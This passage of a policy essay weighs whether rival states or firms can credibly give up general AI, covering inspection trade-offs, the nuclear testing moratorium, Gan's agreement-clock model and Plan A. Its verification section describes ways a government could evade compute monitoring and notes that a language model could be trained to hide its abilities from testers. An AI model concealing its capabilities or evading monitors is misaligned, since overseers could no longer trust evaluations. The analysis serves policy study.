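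The evidence comes from three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq had no forbidden weapons to hide, but its obstruction kept other governments from believing this and contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on arms without inspections. In the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

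Coe and Vaynman also built a mathematical model in which one state might arm in secret and another watches it. An agreement without inspectors can work only if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm for one period, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and τ is the chance that the watching state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the next period. The left side is a cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

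In an example with invented numbers, S is 2, G is 10, k is 0.1 and the small discount is ignored. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the agreement works as long as the watching state would notice at least 39 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the state has to notice 94 per cent. Above 21 per cent, even certain detection is not enough, because the cheater is too likely to succeed before anyone can respond. A larger reserve would raise λ in the same way, so an actor that keeps more of its ability to build general AI has to accept closer monitoring, and beyond some point monitoring alone will not reassure its rivals.

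Inspectors increase the chance of detection, but they also learn things that would help the inspecting state in a conflict. At AI facilities, they would learn where the chips are and how power and cooling reach them, which is what a saboteur needs to know. If they examined the software, they might also learn methods that the inspected actor had kept secret since it stopped building general AI, and the inspecting state could use these to shorten its own breakout time. Each side would then see the other's reserve more clearly and have more reason to fear it.

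Some agreements are still possible despite the trade-off. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman later argued in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can sometimes make arms control possible. A change of government might therefore be a good time to offer inspections of a reserve, even though such changes are also one reason rivals distrust it.

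### Japan and Iran

Two countries with latent nuclear capability show how differently rivals can treat it. Japan has enrichment and reprocessing technology and keeps several tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory, enough for hundreds of weapons. China has complained about the stock, but no government has attacked Japan's plants or seriously threatened to.

On capability alone, Japan should have been at least as worrying as Iran. Politics explains much of the difference in how they were treated. The United States has the means to attack Japan's nuclear plants but, as Japan's ally, little reason to do so. Its security guarantee also gives Japan a reason not to want a bomb. Japan lets the IAEA inspect its plants and has a long record of using them for civilian power. Iran, by contrast, had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, for which it had little civilian need, and its relations with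 Israel and the United States were openly hostile.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign in June 2025. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and they never went. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

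Iran and Western governments blame each other for the deadlock over inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November. Iran had already told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Stephen N R notes in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent.

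Iran may be using the threats as an excuse. But its position also fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, since inspectors who located the surviving equipment and uranium would make both easier to bomb. Without inspectors, other governments have to guess what is there, and they have reason to assume the worst.

On one reading, Iran's hedging invited the attack. Iran moved close enough to a weapon to alarm its enemies, but its capability did not deter them. If it had kept to low enrichment under full inspection, as the 2015 deal required, Israel and the United States would have had a much weaker reason to bomb it. This reading fits Fuhrmann's finding that states racing for a bomb risk preventive attack, while restrained ones face fewer crises.

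The other reading is that Iran was vulnerable because it stopped short of building a weapon. North Korea went on to build weapons, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites. On this view, Iran drew the suspicion that a weapons programme brings without having a weapon to deter an attack. The timing of the attack also suggests that cooperation gave Iran little protection, since it had just declared a plant that inspectors were about to visit.

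The two readings are compatible. A state is probably in most danger when it is close enough to a weapon to alarm others but does not yet have one, and rushing to finish a weapon might have brought the attack on Iran sooner. The second reading also relies on a selective comparison with North Korea, which could already do terrible damage to Seoul with ordinary artillery. Iran could not do comparable damage to either attacker. The comparison with Japan better supports the first reading, though Japan's alliance makes it an imperfect test.

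A country with an AI reserve would hope to be treated as Japan has been, but the main reason for Japan's treatment is hard to copy. The United States and China have the largest AI clusters, and neither can expect the other to judge its reserve as an ally would. Each would look for an equivalent of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which might be far more chips than narrow work needs, or a team that keeps practising how to train general models. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so openly attacking their data centres would be far more dangerous than attacking Iran was. A rival would be more likely to respond with covert sabotage or by racing to build general AI.

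### What outsiders could check

The size of a reserve is the easiest thing to verify. In their survey of verification methods, Scher and Thiergart judge that inspectors could start counting chips within a year. The inspectors would visit declared data centres, check each chip's identity number and install cameras to make sure nobody moved the chips. They would need less access if chips reported their own location, but Scher and Thiergart expect such chips to take several years to develop. Because few companies make advanced chips, they recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Satellites can spot a large construction site but are unlikely to show whether a data centre is for AI.

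Inspectors would find it harder to tell whether the chips were training a model or only running one. Training usually has a different pattern of power use and traffic between chips, but Scher and Thiergart think a government could disguise it, for example by making the training 20 per cent slower. A better method is to let inspectors read the code briefly while they record the power use of an approved task. They could then leave and watch for departures from that pattern. Limiting the links between groups of chips is harder to evade, but it could interfere with permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video.

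These methods were designed for agreements that limit large training runs. Narrow-only restraint needs a different test because it allows an actor to train narrow models but not to run general ones. A monitor that detected only training would flag a new weather model but miss a stored general model being used to answer questions or write code.

The size of a training run is more helpful, since the largest general models take far more compute to train than most narrow ones. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which the owner of a data centre shows what most of its chips were doing and that too little chip time was left over for a forbidden run. This works well against the largest runs, because a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips at 35 per cent of its rated speed can do only about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, less than half of what Grok 4 needed. But even if inspectors could account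 for 98 per cent of that work, the remaining 2 per cent would be about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train a model like DeepSeek-R1.

Real accounts of computing use would be less exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations might involve 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheat could hide forbidden work in the difference.

To tell narrow training from modest general training, inspectors would have to find out what the model was learning. They could read the code and data, which requires no new technology but exposes the owner's secrets. Scher and Thiergart describe a less intrusive method in which the owner records the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then repeat small parts of the training in a data centre that both sides trust, and report only whether the record is true. In principle, this can confirm almost anything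 about a run, including whether the model learned from amino acids or from text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method would take one to five years to develop. The trusted data centre may be the hardest part, because both governments have to believe it will not leak.

This method could probably confirm that an honest actor's protein model was what it seemed. It would be less reliable against a dishonest actor, who could, for instance, encode ordinary text in the four letters of DNA. Inspectors might catch this by comparing the data with public gene collections or looking for the statistical patterns of language, but nobody seems to have tested such checks against a determined government. Examining a coding assistant's data would not settle the matter, because the two sides would first have to agree on whether a coding assistant is narrow.

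Inspectors could also test the finished model. Secure hardware can, in theory, confirm that the model being tested is the one in use, without revealing its contents. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough for this when the adversary is a government. They also note that testers cannot be sure of finding everything a model can do. If a model fails a test of legal reasoning, that is convincing evidence of its limits if it is a protein model, which cannot accept the question as input, but weak evidence if it is a language model, which its owner may have trained to hide its abilities.

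People may be the best source of information about intentions. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to work for many kinds of agreement. They estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to leading AI models or to make the chips, which is few enough to track. If a team quietly returned to building general AI, some of its members would know, although a government could choose them for loyalty or threaten them.

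None of these methods would find an unused general model stored on a disk. Outsiders could verify the size of the reserve fairly well and, with more work, could rule out the largest training runs. For smaller runs, they could tell narrow from general training only with access that few governments have been willing to give. Special hardware might eventually reduce the need for such access. Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that rivals could come to trust this hardware by designing it together or by each supplying overlapping parts.

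### Which signals of restraint are worth believing

Since inspection leaves so much uncertain, the restraining actor will also want to show that its promise is sincere. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It covers restraint in using AI that a country already has, whereas a narrow-only actor promises not to build such AI. The narrow-only promise should be somewhat easier to believe, because breaking it takes time and rivals may notice before the actor is too strong to punish. The actor loses most of this advantage if it keeps a frontier model in storage.

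A signal is convincing only if a state that secretly planned to break its promise would be unwilling to send it. Spending money alone fails this test. An aggressive state also wants to avoid an attack while it prepares, and it expects a larger reward at the end, so it will pay as much as a sincere state. Patell and Guest add that intentions may change once a country has overwhelming power, so even an honest signal today may be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

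Public promises are easy to make and work mainly because breaking them is embarrassing. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited. A promise to give up general AI might have more support at home if voters feared the technology themselves. But a government could still say that circumstances had changed, and keeping a reserve would suggest that it had always expected to do so.

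Open inspection is a greater burden on the actor, which has to reveal some secrets for as long as the inspection lasts. Most of its value comes from what the inspectors find, which depends on the methods described above. Expelling the inspectors would also warn rivals, but the warning is useful only if it leaves them time to respond. If the actor could run a stored model within days, rivals might learn of the expulsion and the breakout at almost the same time.

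Giving up chips is more convincing because it hurts a would-be cheat more than a sincere actor. An actor that never intends to train a general model loses only its insurance, while one planning a breakout loses the means to carry it out. Having fewer chips also slows any breakout, since a training run takes about ten times as long on a tenth of the chips. The actor would have to destroy the chips or put them beyond its own reach, because it could buy back or rent chips it had sold. It would also have to stop buying new ones.

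Dispersing the staff works similarly but is harder to verify, because a government can announce that it has closed a laboratory and then rehire the same people elsewhere. The signal should become more believable after a year or two, as the team's knowledge goes out of date. However, some of the researchers would probably join companies still building general AI, so the actor might reassure one rival while strengthening another. Coding agents could also make a small remaining team more capable than it looked.

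Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an action that makes the feared behaviour very difficult or impossible. For narrow-only restraint, this would mean deleting the general models and dismantling the large clusters. Rivals would have to believe both that the known systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed, and the second claim is especially hard to prove. The most convincing signals would therefore also eliminate the reserve capability that the actor had kept as insurance.

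A restraining actor does not have to remove all doubt, though. Patell and Guest point out that rivals may be unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive lead, whether this country would get one, and whether it would use that lead against them. Given these doubts, a moderate increase in confidence may be enough to stop rivals from taking drastic action, and it has to last only until the situation changes. For example, an actor might reduce its reserve until a breakout would take six months, and allow enough inspection for rivals to notice a breakout within a month or two. The actor would keep some insurance, and rivals would have time to respond. For this to work, the actor would also have to delete its stored frontier models or let others control access to them.

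### Conditional promises by firms

AI companies have already made commitments that depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, the company could similarly lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures.

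These clauses concern safeguards on general AI, and neither company promised not to build it. They still resemble a reserve held as insurance, because competitors know in advance what would end the restraint and can avoid it if they want the safeguards to continue. OpenAI's promise of a public announcement would also give others some notice. A firm that gave up general AI could similarly promise to stay with narrow systems unless a competitor trained a general model above a stated size.

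The promise is weaker because the firm judges for itself whether the condition has been met. It may know little about a competitor's safeguards and have a commercial reason to think badly of them. A firm holding to narrow AI would have the same difficulty judging whether a competitor had started a secret training run. Companies can also rewrite their policies, as OpenAI and Anthropic have each done several times, so a competitor cannot assume that this year's condition will apply next year. The promise would be more believable if an outside body decided whether the condition had been met, but the firm would lose control over when it could use the capability it holds in reserve.

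Foreign governments may pay little attention to the distinction between a company's capabilities and those of its home state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent company. The analysts repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. If a firm gave up general AI but kept its chips and engineers, a foreign rival might therefore count them as part of the national reserve and ask whether the government could take them over, regardless of what the firm had promised.

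## How restraint can end in a sudden race

The nuclear testing moratorium is the nearest precedent for rivals halting a technology while keeping the means to resume it. From late 1958 until September 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded no nuclear weapons. They had no treaty and no inspectors in one another's countries. Each had promised to stop testing while negotiators in Geneva tried to agree on a permanent ban, and each kept its weapons laboratories open.

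### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

All three countries held last-minute tests in September and October 1958, before the pause began, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). American laboratories fired 29 shots in October alone, four of them on the last day. An agreed date for giving up general AI might cause a similar rush, since every developer would want to train and store one more model before then.

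Khrushchev decided in July 1961 to resume nuclear testing. AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* recounts that he announced this at a special meeting in the Kremlin, where only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected. Sakharov thought new tests would achieve little technically and would damage international security, but he obeyed and helped prepare them. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Union*, Khrushchev told him on 10 July to develop a 100-megaton bomb. A reduced version exploded on 30 October.

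The designers saved time by reusing old work. *The possibility of bigger bangs* (2021) explains that Soviet engineers had developed the bomb's enormous casing in 1956 for a design they later scrapped, and had kept it in storage. By 1961 they also had a much more efficient way of designing hydrogen bombs, thanks to a 1958 breakthrough. An actor that had refrained from building general AI could build it quickly in much the same way, using chips it already owned and methods that researchers had found in the meantime.

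Moscow radio announced one morning that the Soviet Union would resume nuclear testing, and Time reported that the first bomb exploded 49 hours later. More than 40 tests followed within two months. In his 1962 address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, published by the White House, President Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had been preparing in secret for many months. Khrushchev ordered the tests in July, only about seven weeks before the first one, so if Kennedy was right, preparations had begun before the formal decision. Preparing did not violate the moratorium, which covered only explosions. A ban on training general AI would have the same gap if it let everyone assemble the chips, data and staff for a training run.

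The United States was much slower. Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September, and they began within two weeks. But American designers could test the largest weapons only in the atmosphere, and those tests did not start until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the first Soviet one. The US Air Force had disbanded the unit that supported atmospheric testing on 16 August 1961, about two weeks before the Soviet series began. Time's *The Atom* reported that the laboratories had developed some 30 weapons since 1958 and wanted to test them fully. But the laboratories lacked a working test operation, with its aircraft, instruments and crews.

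Some of the delay was political. The State Department's *October 1961* lists a letter of 9 October in which the Pentagon was still seeking Kennedy's approval for a comprehensive test programme. He announced preparations for atmospheric tests on 2 November, two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing, and gave the final authorisation the following March. An AI developer with a million chips could complete a frontier training run in less than the two months Kennedy took to order the preparations.

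Kennedy expected some people to suggest another moratorium on nuclear tests, with test preparations kept in constant readiness. His government had studied this and found it "impossible of execution", because top scientists would not keep concentrating on an experiment that might never take place. An AI reserve could face the same problem. Kennedy was defending an unwelcome decision, though, and may have overstated the point. In 1963, after a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, the United States did set up a programme to stay ready for them. According to a second report in Time's *The Atom*, Kennedy also wanted any future inspection system to cover preparations as well as tests.

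The Soviet head start was not decisive. Kennedy said the tests had not given the Soviet Union superiority, though further series might do so if the West stood still. Both countries already had nuclear arsenals, so the United States could safely be eight months behind. Two countries that had given up general AI would have no such protection unless they could quickly bring stored models back into use.

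### Why a disarmed world might be nervous

In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), the strategist Thomas Schelling argued that disarmament would create a nervous world, in which a dozen or so countries would keep plans to rebuild their nuclear weapons at very short notice and to attack one another's rebuilding sites. In any crisis, each would worry that another had already started rebuilding. The first country to finish a few bombs could use them to stop the others, so even a country that wanted no weapons would be afraid to wait.

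Supporters of disarmament reply that the danger depends on how quickly and secretly a country could rebuild. Schelling himself argued in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962) that the stability of a disarmed world would depend on how a rearmament race would go, especially whether a small head start would be decisive. If rebuilding takes a year and everyone can see it, other countries have most of that year to respond, and nobody has to start rebuilding because of a rumour.

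Slow rebuilding helps only if other countries can see it. Suppose two countries each need a time B to rebuild, and the second discovers the first country's work after a delay D and starts at once. The second will finish D later, however long B is. A long B makes it more likely that the discovery comes before the first country has finished, when threats or talks can still achieve something. But if the work stays secret until the end, D equals B, so the longer rebuilding takes, the longer the cheating country's lead.

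An AI reserve that includes a stored frontier model would create something like Schelling's nervous world, because its owner could have general AI running within days. If the reserve held only chips in known data centres, with no stored model, building general AI would be slower and more visible. But known data centres are easy targets, so some temptation to strike first would remain.

### From trigger to race

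A breakout can begin without a plan to dominate anyone. According to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev was under pressure from his own military when he resumed nuclear testing during a crisis over Berlin. A government might restart general AI because of a war scare, a change of leader, or an intelligence report that a rival had already started. That report could be wrong, since a rival that moved a lot of chips to train a large video model would give many of the same signs.

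The first physical step toward building general AI is to take chips off narrow work. Outsiders might notice if weather forecasts or drug screening stopped as a result. Putting idle chips to use attracts less attention, so a reserve with a lot of spare capacity is quicker to use and harder to watch than one busy with narrow work.

Suppose the country has no stored general model and needs a year to build one. It might spend the first eight months preparing and running small experiments that look like ordinary research. The main training run starts in month nine and takes about six weeks, and post-training and testing take the rest of the year. If a rival with a similar reserve notices the experiments in month three and restarts immediately, it finishes three months behind. If it notices only the main run and then spends a month deciding what to do, it finishes about ten months behind.

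The rival will rarely be certain that the other side is cheating. Inspectors might report unexplained power use, the site's owner might say it was training a weather model, and officials might disagree about whether to believe this. If the other side is cheating, every week spent checking adds a week to its lead. But acting sooner increases the risk of starting a race over a false alarm.

If the rival decides the breakout is real, it can demand an inspection, sabotage the project or restart its own. Restarting needs no cooperation and is less violent than bombing a data centre, but it removes the first country's best reason to stop. Both would then develop general AI at full speed without knowing how far the other had got. If a third country had held back because these two did, it would have to decide whether to join them.

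In an open breakout, the country announces that it is leaving, and its rival can start the same day. The departing country's only lead is what it prepared beforehand. The Soviet Union combined secret and open breakout in 1961, when it secretly prepared to resume nuclear testing and announced the resumption two days before the first test.

### A window that shrinks while everyone complies

Gan argues that the time available to respond to a breakout shrinks during a pause even if nobody cheats, an effect he calls the agreement clock. In his main example, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop developing more capable AI, but their compute keeps growing. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If it breaks out later, it has more compute for its own research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the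 square root of compute, so after a year the follower's own research would go twice as fast.

After 24 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 5.74 months. The gap in capability has not changed, so anyone who watched only the two countries' best models would miss this. A standard for detecting cheating can also become too lax as the pause continues. Discovering a breakout after ten months would be soon enough at the start, but too late a year in, when the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up.

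The shorter window makes monitoring more expensive. Suppose monitoring finds evidence of a secret breakout at an average rate of m findings a month. Over a response window of w months, the chance that it finds nothing is e^(−mw). With Gan's payoffs of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 3.2 for an unanswered breakout and 1.0 for a race, a country has no reason to cheat if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

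This simplifies to

m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w ≈ 0.383/w

Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from pausing after paying for monitoring |
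|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than accept the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Even at the start of the pause, the minimum level of monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a breakout. Reducing a cheat's chance of escaping notice to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either country would accept in the example.

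These dates follow from inputs that Gan chose. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the monitoring cost is also illustrative. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause. If it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. Cooperation can last only until month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breakout or compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

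Changing the risk of catastrophe also moves the dates a lot. With an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1 the threat to restart is not credible, and after month 10.4 monitoring costs too much. With a 28 per cent chance, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately. The shrinking window is a firmer result than any of the dates, because in Gan's model the window shrinks whenever the follower's research capacity grows while both sides pause.

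Cooperation cannot last as long between more similar rivals. A follower that has the leader's compute but is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause, so the agreement cannot begin at the standard monitoring cost. If the two are also equal in capability, as two countries that had each stored the same frontier models would be, there is no gap to close, and the limit depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes the equivalent of the first 12 months of full-speed development, but it cannot start if six months is enough.

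The window in Gan's model might shrink more slowly if countries used only narrow AI. Gan assumes that compute keeps growing throughout the pause, but countries would have less commercial reason to buy so many chips if they weren't running general AI services. If they bought only enough to replace old chips, the window would stop shrinking in the model, although better training methods could still shorten it in practice. It would start shrinking again if a country kept buying chips to keep its reserve up to date.

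### Plan A and the chance that a long halt fails

The most detailed proposal for a long halt is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the world is on course to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown".

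Under Plan A, the two governments let existing companies keep training AI in monitored data centres, with a limit on capability that rises over time. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. People keep using these systems, including for research on how to make more advanced AI safe. Plan A therefore slows and later pauses the development of general AI, whereas narrow-only restraint would forbid general AI altogether. A narrow-only agreement could still collapse for many of the same reasons as Plan A.

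The group behind the plan is fairly pessimistic about whether such agreements last. One member estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years. If the danger were the same every year, that would be about 7 per cent a year, and only a quarter of such agreements would survive twenty years. Another estimate gives a 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes the agreement in the first ten years, or comes close enough to force the others to respond. The two figures should not be added, because the discovery of a covert project could itself break the agreement.

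Both are judgements, but the history of arms control makes the first plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that the START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, until New START expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal lasted only a few years. It concludes that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

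Estimates of how many chips a cheat could hide are easy to confuse because they are shares of different totals. Astral Codex Ten reports that the two governments could trace all but about 1.5 per cent of the chips that exist when the deal begins. The plan's separate estimate is that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute. In the version of the scenario where China cheats, its project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips when the world has 200 million, or 0.25 per cent.

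Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's compute, though not a third of the world's. The chips evaded American export controls, but the Chinese government may know about them and could still declare them under an agreement.

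The AI Futures Project expects a covert project with so few chips to need more than a decade to build superintelligence. That estimate holds only if progress continues to require a great deal of compute. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter noted that if the American and Chinese governments both knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, either could use it without the other knowing. The agreement would then last only if both governments were worried enough about losing control of the AI not to use the algorithm.

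### Stored compute as fuel

Plan A allows data centres to keep growing, partly because more compute can make AI safer. With more chips, developers could use less efficient designs whose reasoning people can read. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the same chips would make a collapse of the agreement much more dangerous. He worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and each improved system does the next round of research faster.

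Under the plan's own figures, compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year from 2030 to 2033, or about 100-fold in total. It grows about another 100-fold by 2040, making it 10,000 times larger than in 2030. The AI Futures Project also estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than in 2030. In 2040 it would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600. An explosion that would have taken a year might then take about a day.

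Unused algorithms add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies publish the new methods they discover, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods almost at once. Davidson also expects more companies and countries to acquire enough compute and knowledge to start an intelligence explosion during the 2030s. Each would have reason to fear that another might go first, much as in Schelling's disarmed world.

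The result depends heavily on how strongly compute speeds up research. Gan's square-root assumption gives much smaller numbers than the AI Futures Project's rule, and a weaker effect is also possible. The table applies each assumption to an explosion that would have taken a year.

| Effect of ten times more compute | With 100 times more compute | With 10,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times faster (AI Futures Project) | 25 times faster, 15 days | 625 times faster, 14 hours |
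| 3.2 times faster (Gan's square root) | 10 times faster, 37 days | 100 times faster, 4 days |
| 2 times faster (for comparison) | 4 times faster, 3 months | 16 times faster, 3 weeks |

The growth of compute is uncertain too. Plan A projects that it will slow to between 0.1 and 0.3 orders of magnitude a year after 2033, and Davidson mostly uses the middle of that range. With the five-times rule, the low end gives about a 240-fold speed-up by 2040 and the high end about a 1,600-fold speed-up.

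All these figures assume that the same rule holds over a 10,000-fold increase, far beyond anything anyone has tested. Some steps may not get faster with more chips, because one experiment has to finish before researchers can design the next, or because a machine has to be repaired. If such steps made up 5 per cent of a year-long explosion, it would still take at least 18 days however much compute was available. An explosion lasting a single day therefore probably doesn't deserve much weight, but one lasting weeks would still be too fast for most governments.

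The figures also describe the world's total compute, which no single country would control. Under Plan A, the United States would have 35 per cent of it in 2040 and China 20 per cent, compared with 80 and 8 per cent before the deal. The United States would then have about 4,400 times as much compute as in 2030, and China about 25,000 times as much. If the deal collapsed, China's research would therefore speed up more than that of the United States. Davidson separately worries that the plan would give China a better chance of winning the race that followed.

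A covert project would gain less than a country that openly seized its own monitored data centres. Most of the project's chips would date from before the agreement, so it would benefit from the published algorithms but not from the growth in declared compute. The build-up of compute and algorithms is mainly a danger when a large country leaves the agreement. Plan A would let each side destroy the other's new data centres if that happens, but Davidson doubts they would do it.

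Davidson concedes that his objection matters less to someone who thinks disaster is almost certain without an agreement, because a faster explosion could hardly make things worse. It matters most if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, because a failed agreement might then create the danger.

Narrow-only restraint would probably leave fewer chips available for an intelligence explosion, since narrow science uses only a small fraction of the chips that general AI does. The country would also need a system able to do AI research, which it might have to train first. But a large, regularly updated reserve that included a capable general model in storage would have most of what Davidson describes.

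### What haste does to safety testing

In a race, a rival can catch up while a developer tests its model. When progress is very fast, even a developer that wants to test carefully may have trouble doing so. At today's speed, it is reasonable to watch how a system behaves in a month of trial use. At 25 times that speed, that month would bring as much progress as two years at today's pace, so a developer that insisted on the trial could fall too far behind to catch up.

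Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much rushing would reduce safety. Safety research makes AI less dangerous at every later level of capability, and a year of it at the normal pace reduces the danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. In the main scenario, developing AI at full speed takes 18 months, so research during that time reduces the danger of the final steps to about a fifth. If the same development took three weeks, safety research at its normal pace would reduce the danger by only about 6 per cent. This calculation leaves out that fast AI researchers might speed up safety work as well. A shorter development also means less time spent running dangerous systems.

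Safety research during the pause could matter more than the haste at the end. Three years of research at the same rate would reduce the danger to less than 5 per cent of its original level. On these numbers, a pause followed by a frantic race would still be safer than no pause. Davidson claims that a race after a broken agreement would be more dangerous than if there had never been an agreement. This would be true only if safety research during the pause achieved much less than Gan assumes.

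Safety research on one kind of AI may not apply to the next. If the field had paused before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, safety researchers might have had to discard much of their work afterwards. Restricting the field to narrow AI would make this worse, because safety researchers would have few general systems to study. If a developer then abandoned the restraint, it could have years of extra compute but little new knowledge of how to use it safely.

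One Plan A author draws a similar distinction between ten-year slowdowns. The author puts the chance of a great future at 95 per cent if governments carry out Plan A well, 50 per cent if they simply cap compute with no exception for safety research, and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These numbers are personal guesses. An actor that forgoes general AI could perhaps gain some of the benefit a simple cap loses by letting safety researchers run old general models, though this would relax the narrow-only rule and exercise more of the capacity it holds in reserve.

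### Whether pauses have caused jumps before

Writers on AI use "overhang" for potential that builds up unused and could then produce a sudden jump. They disagree about how often this has happened with other technologies. One much-discussed example is the naval treaty signed in Washington in 1922, which largely stopped countries from building new battleship fleets until it ended in 1936. By one count, the tonnage of the US Navy grew 5.8-fold between 1940 and 1945. Aircraft had kept improving during the treaty years, and the Navy added 27 large aircraft carriers to the seven it had at the start of the war.

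Sceptics reply that the United States built those ships because it was at war, and would have built many with or without the treaty. The tonnage figures are also unreliable, since they mix warships with auxiliary vessels and ships in reserve. Most other great powers had no similar jump in tonnage. Land-speed records fit the idea of an overhang somewhat better, but the faster progress did not last, and few people were trying to break them. The sceptics conclude that overhangs are uncommon.

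The nuclear testing moratorium looks more like a case of restraint ending in a sudden race. Burr and Montford report that the United States and the Soviet Union together tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. With Britain, they had held 231 atmospheric tests in the six years from 1953 to 1958. The first figure includes underground tests and the second does not, but the pace had clearly risen. The Berlin crisis explains part of the increase, and more tests do not necessarily mean much better weapons. Still, the stored casing and the 30 or so American designs awaiting full tests show how work can accumulate during a pause and then be tested within a short period.

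There are few deliberate halts to learn from, and none involved a technology that could help with its own development. AI developers can also produce a jump in capability unusually directly, by applying an existing training method to more chips as soon as they are available, whereas a shipyard has to build each new ship.

A jump might still leave AI behind where it would have been without the pause. A country that broke out after five years might make two years' worth of progress in a few months and still be three years behind the uninterrupted path. The pause would have delayed general AI, but that delay would do little to help a rival that had only those few months to respond.

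## Arrangements that limit how a reserve can be used

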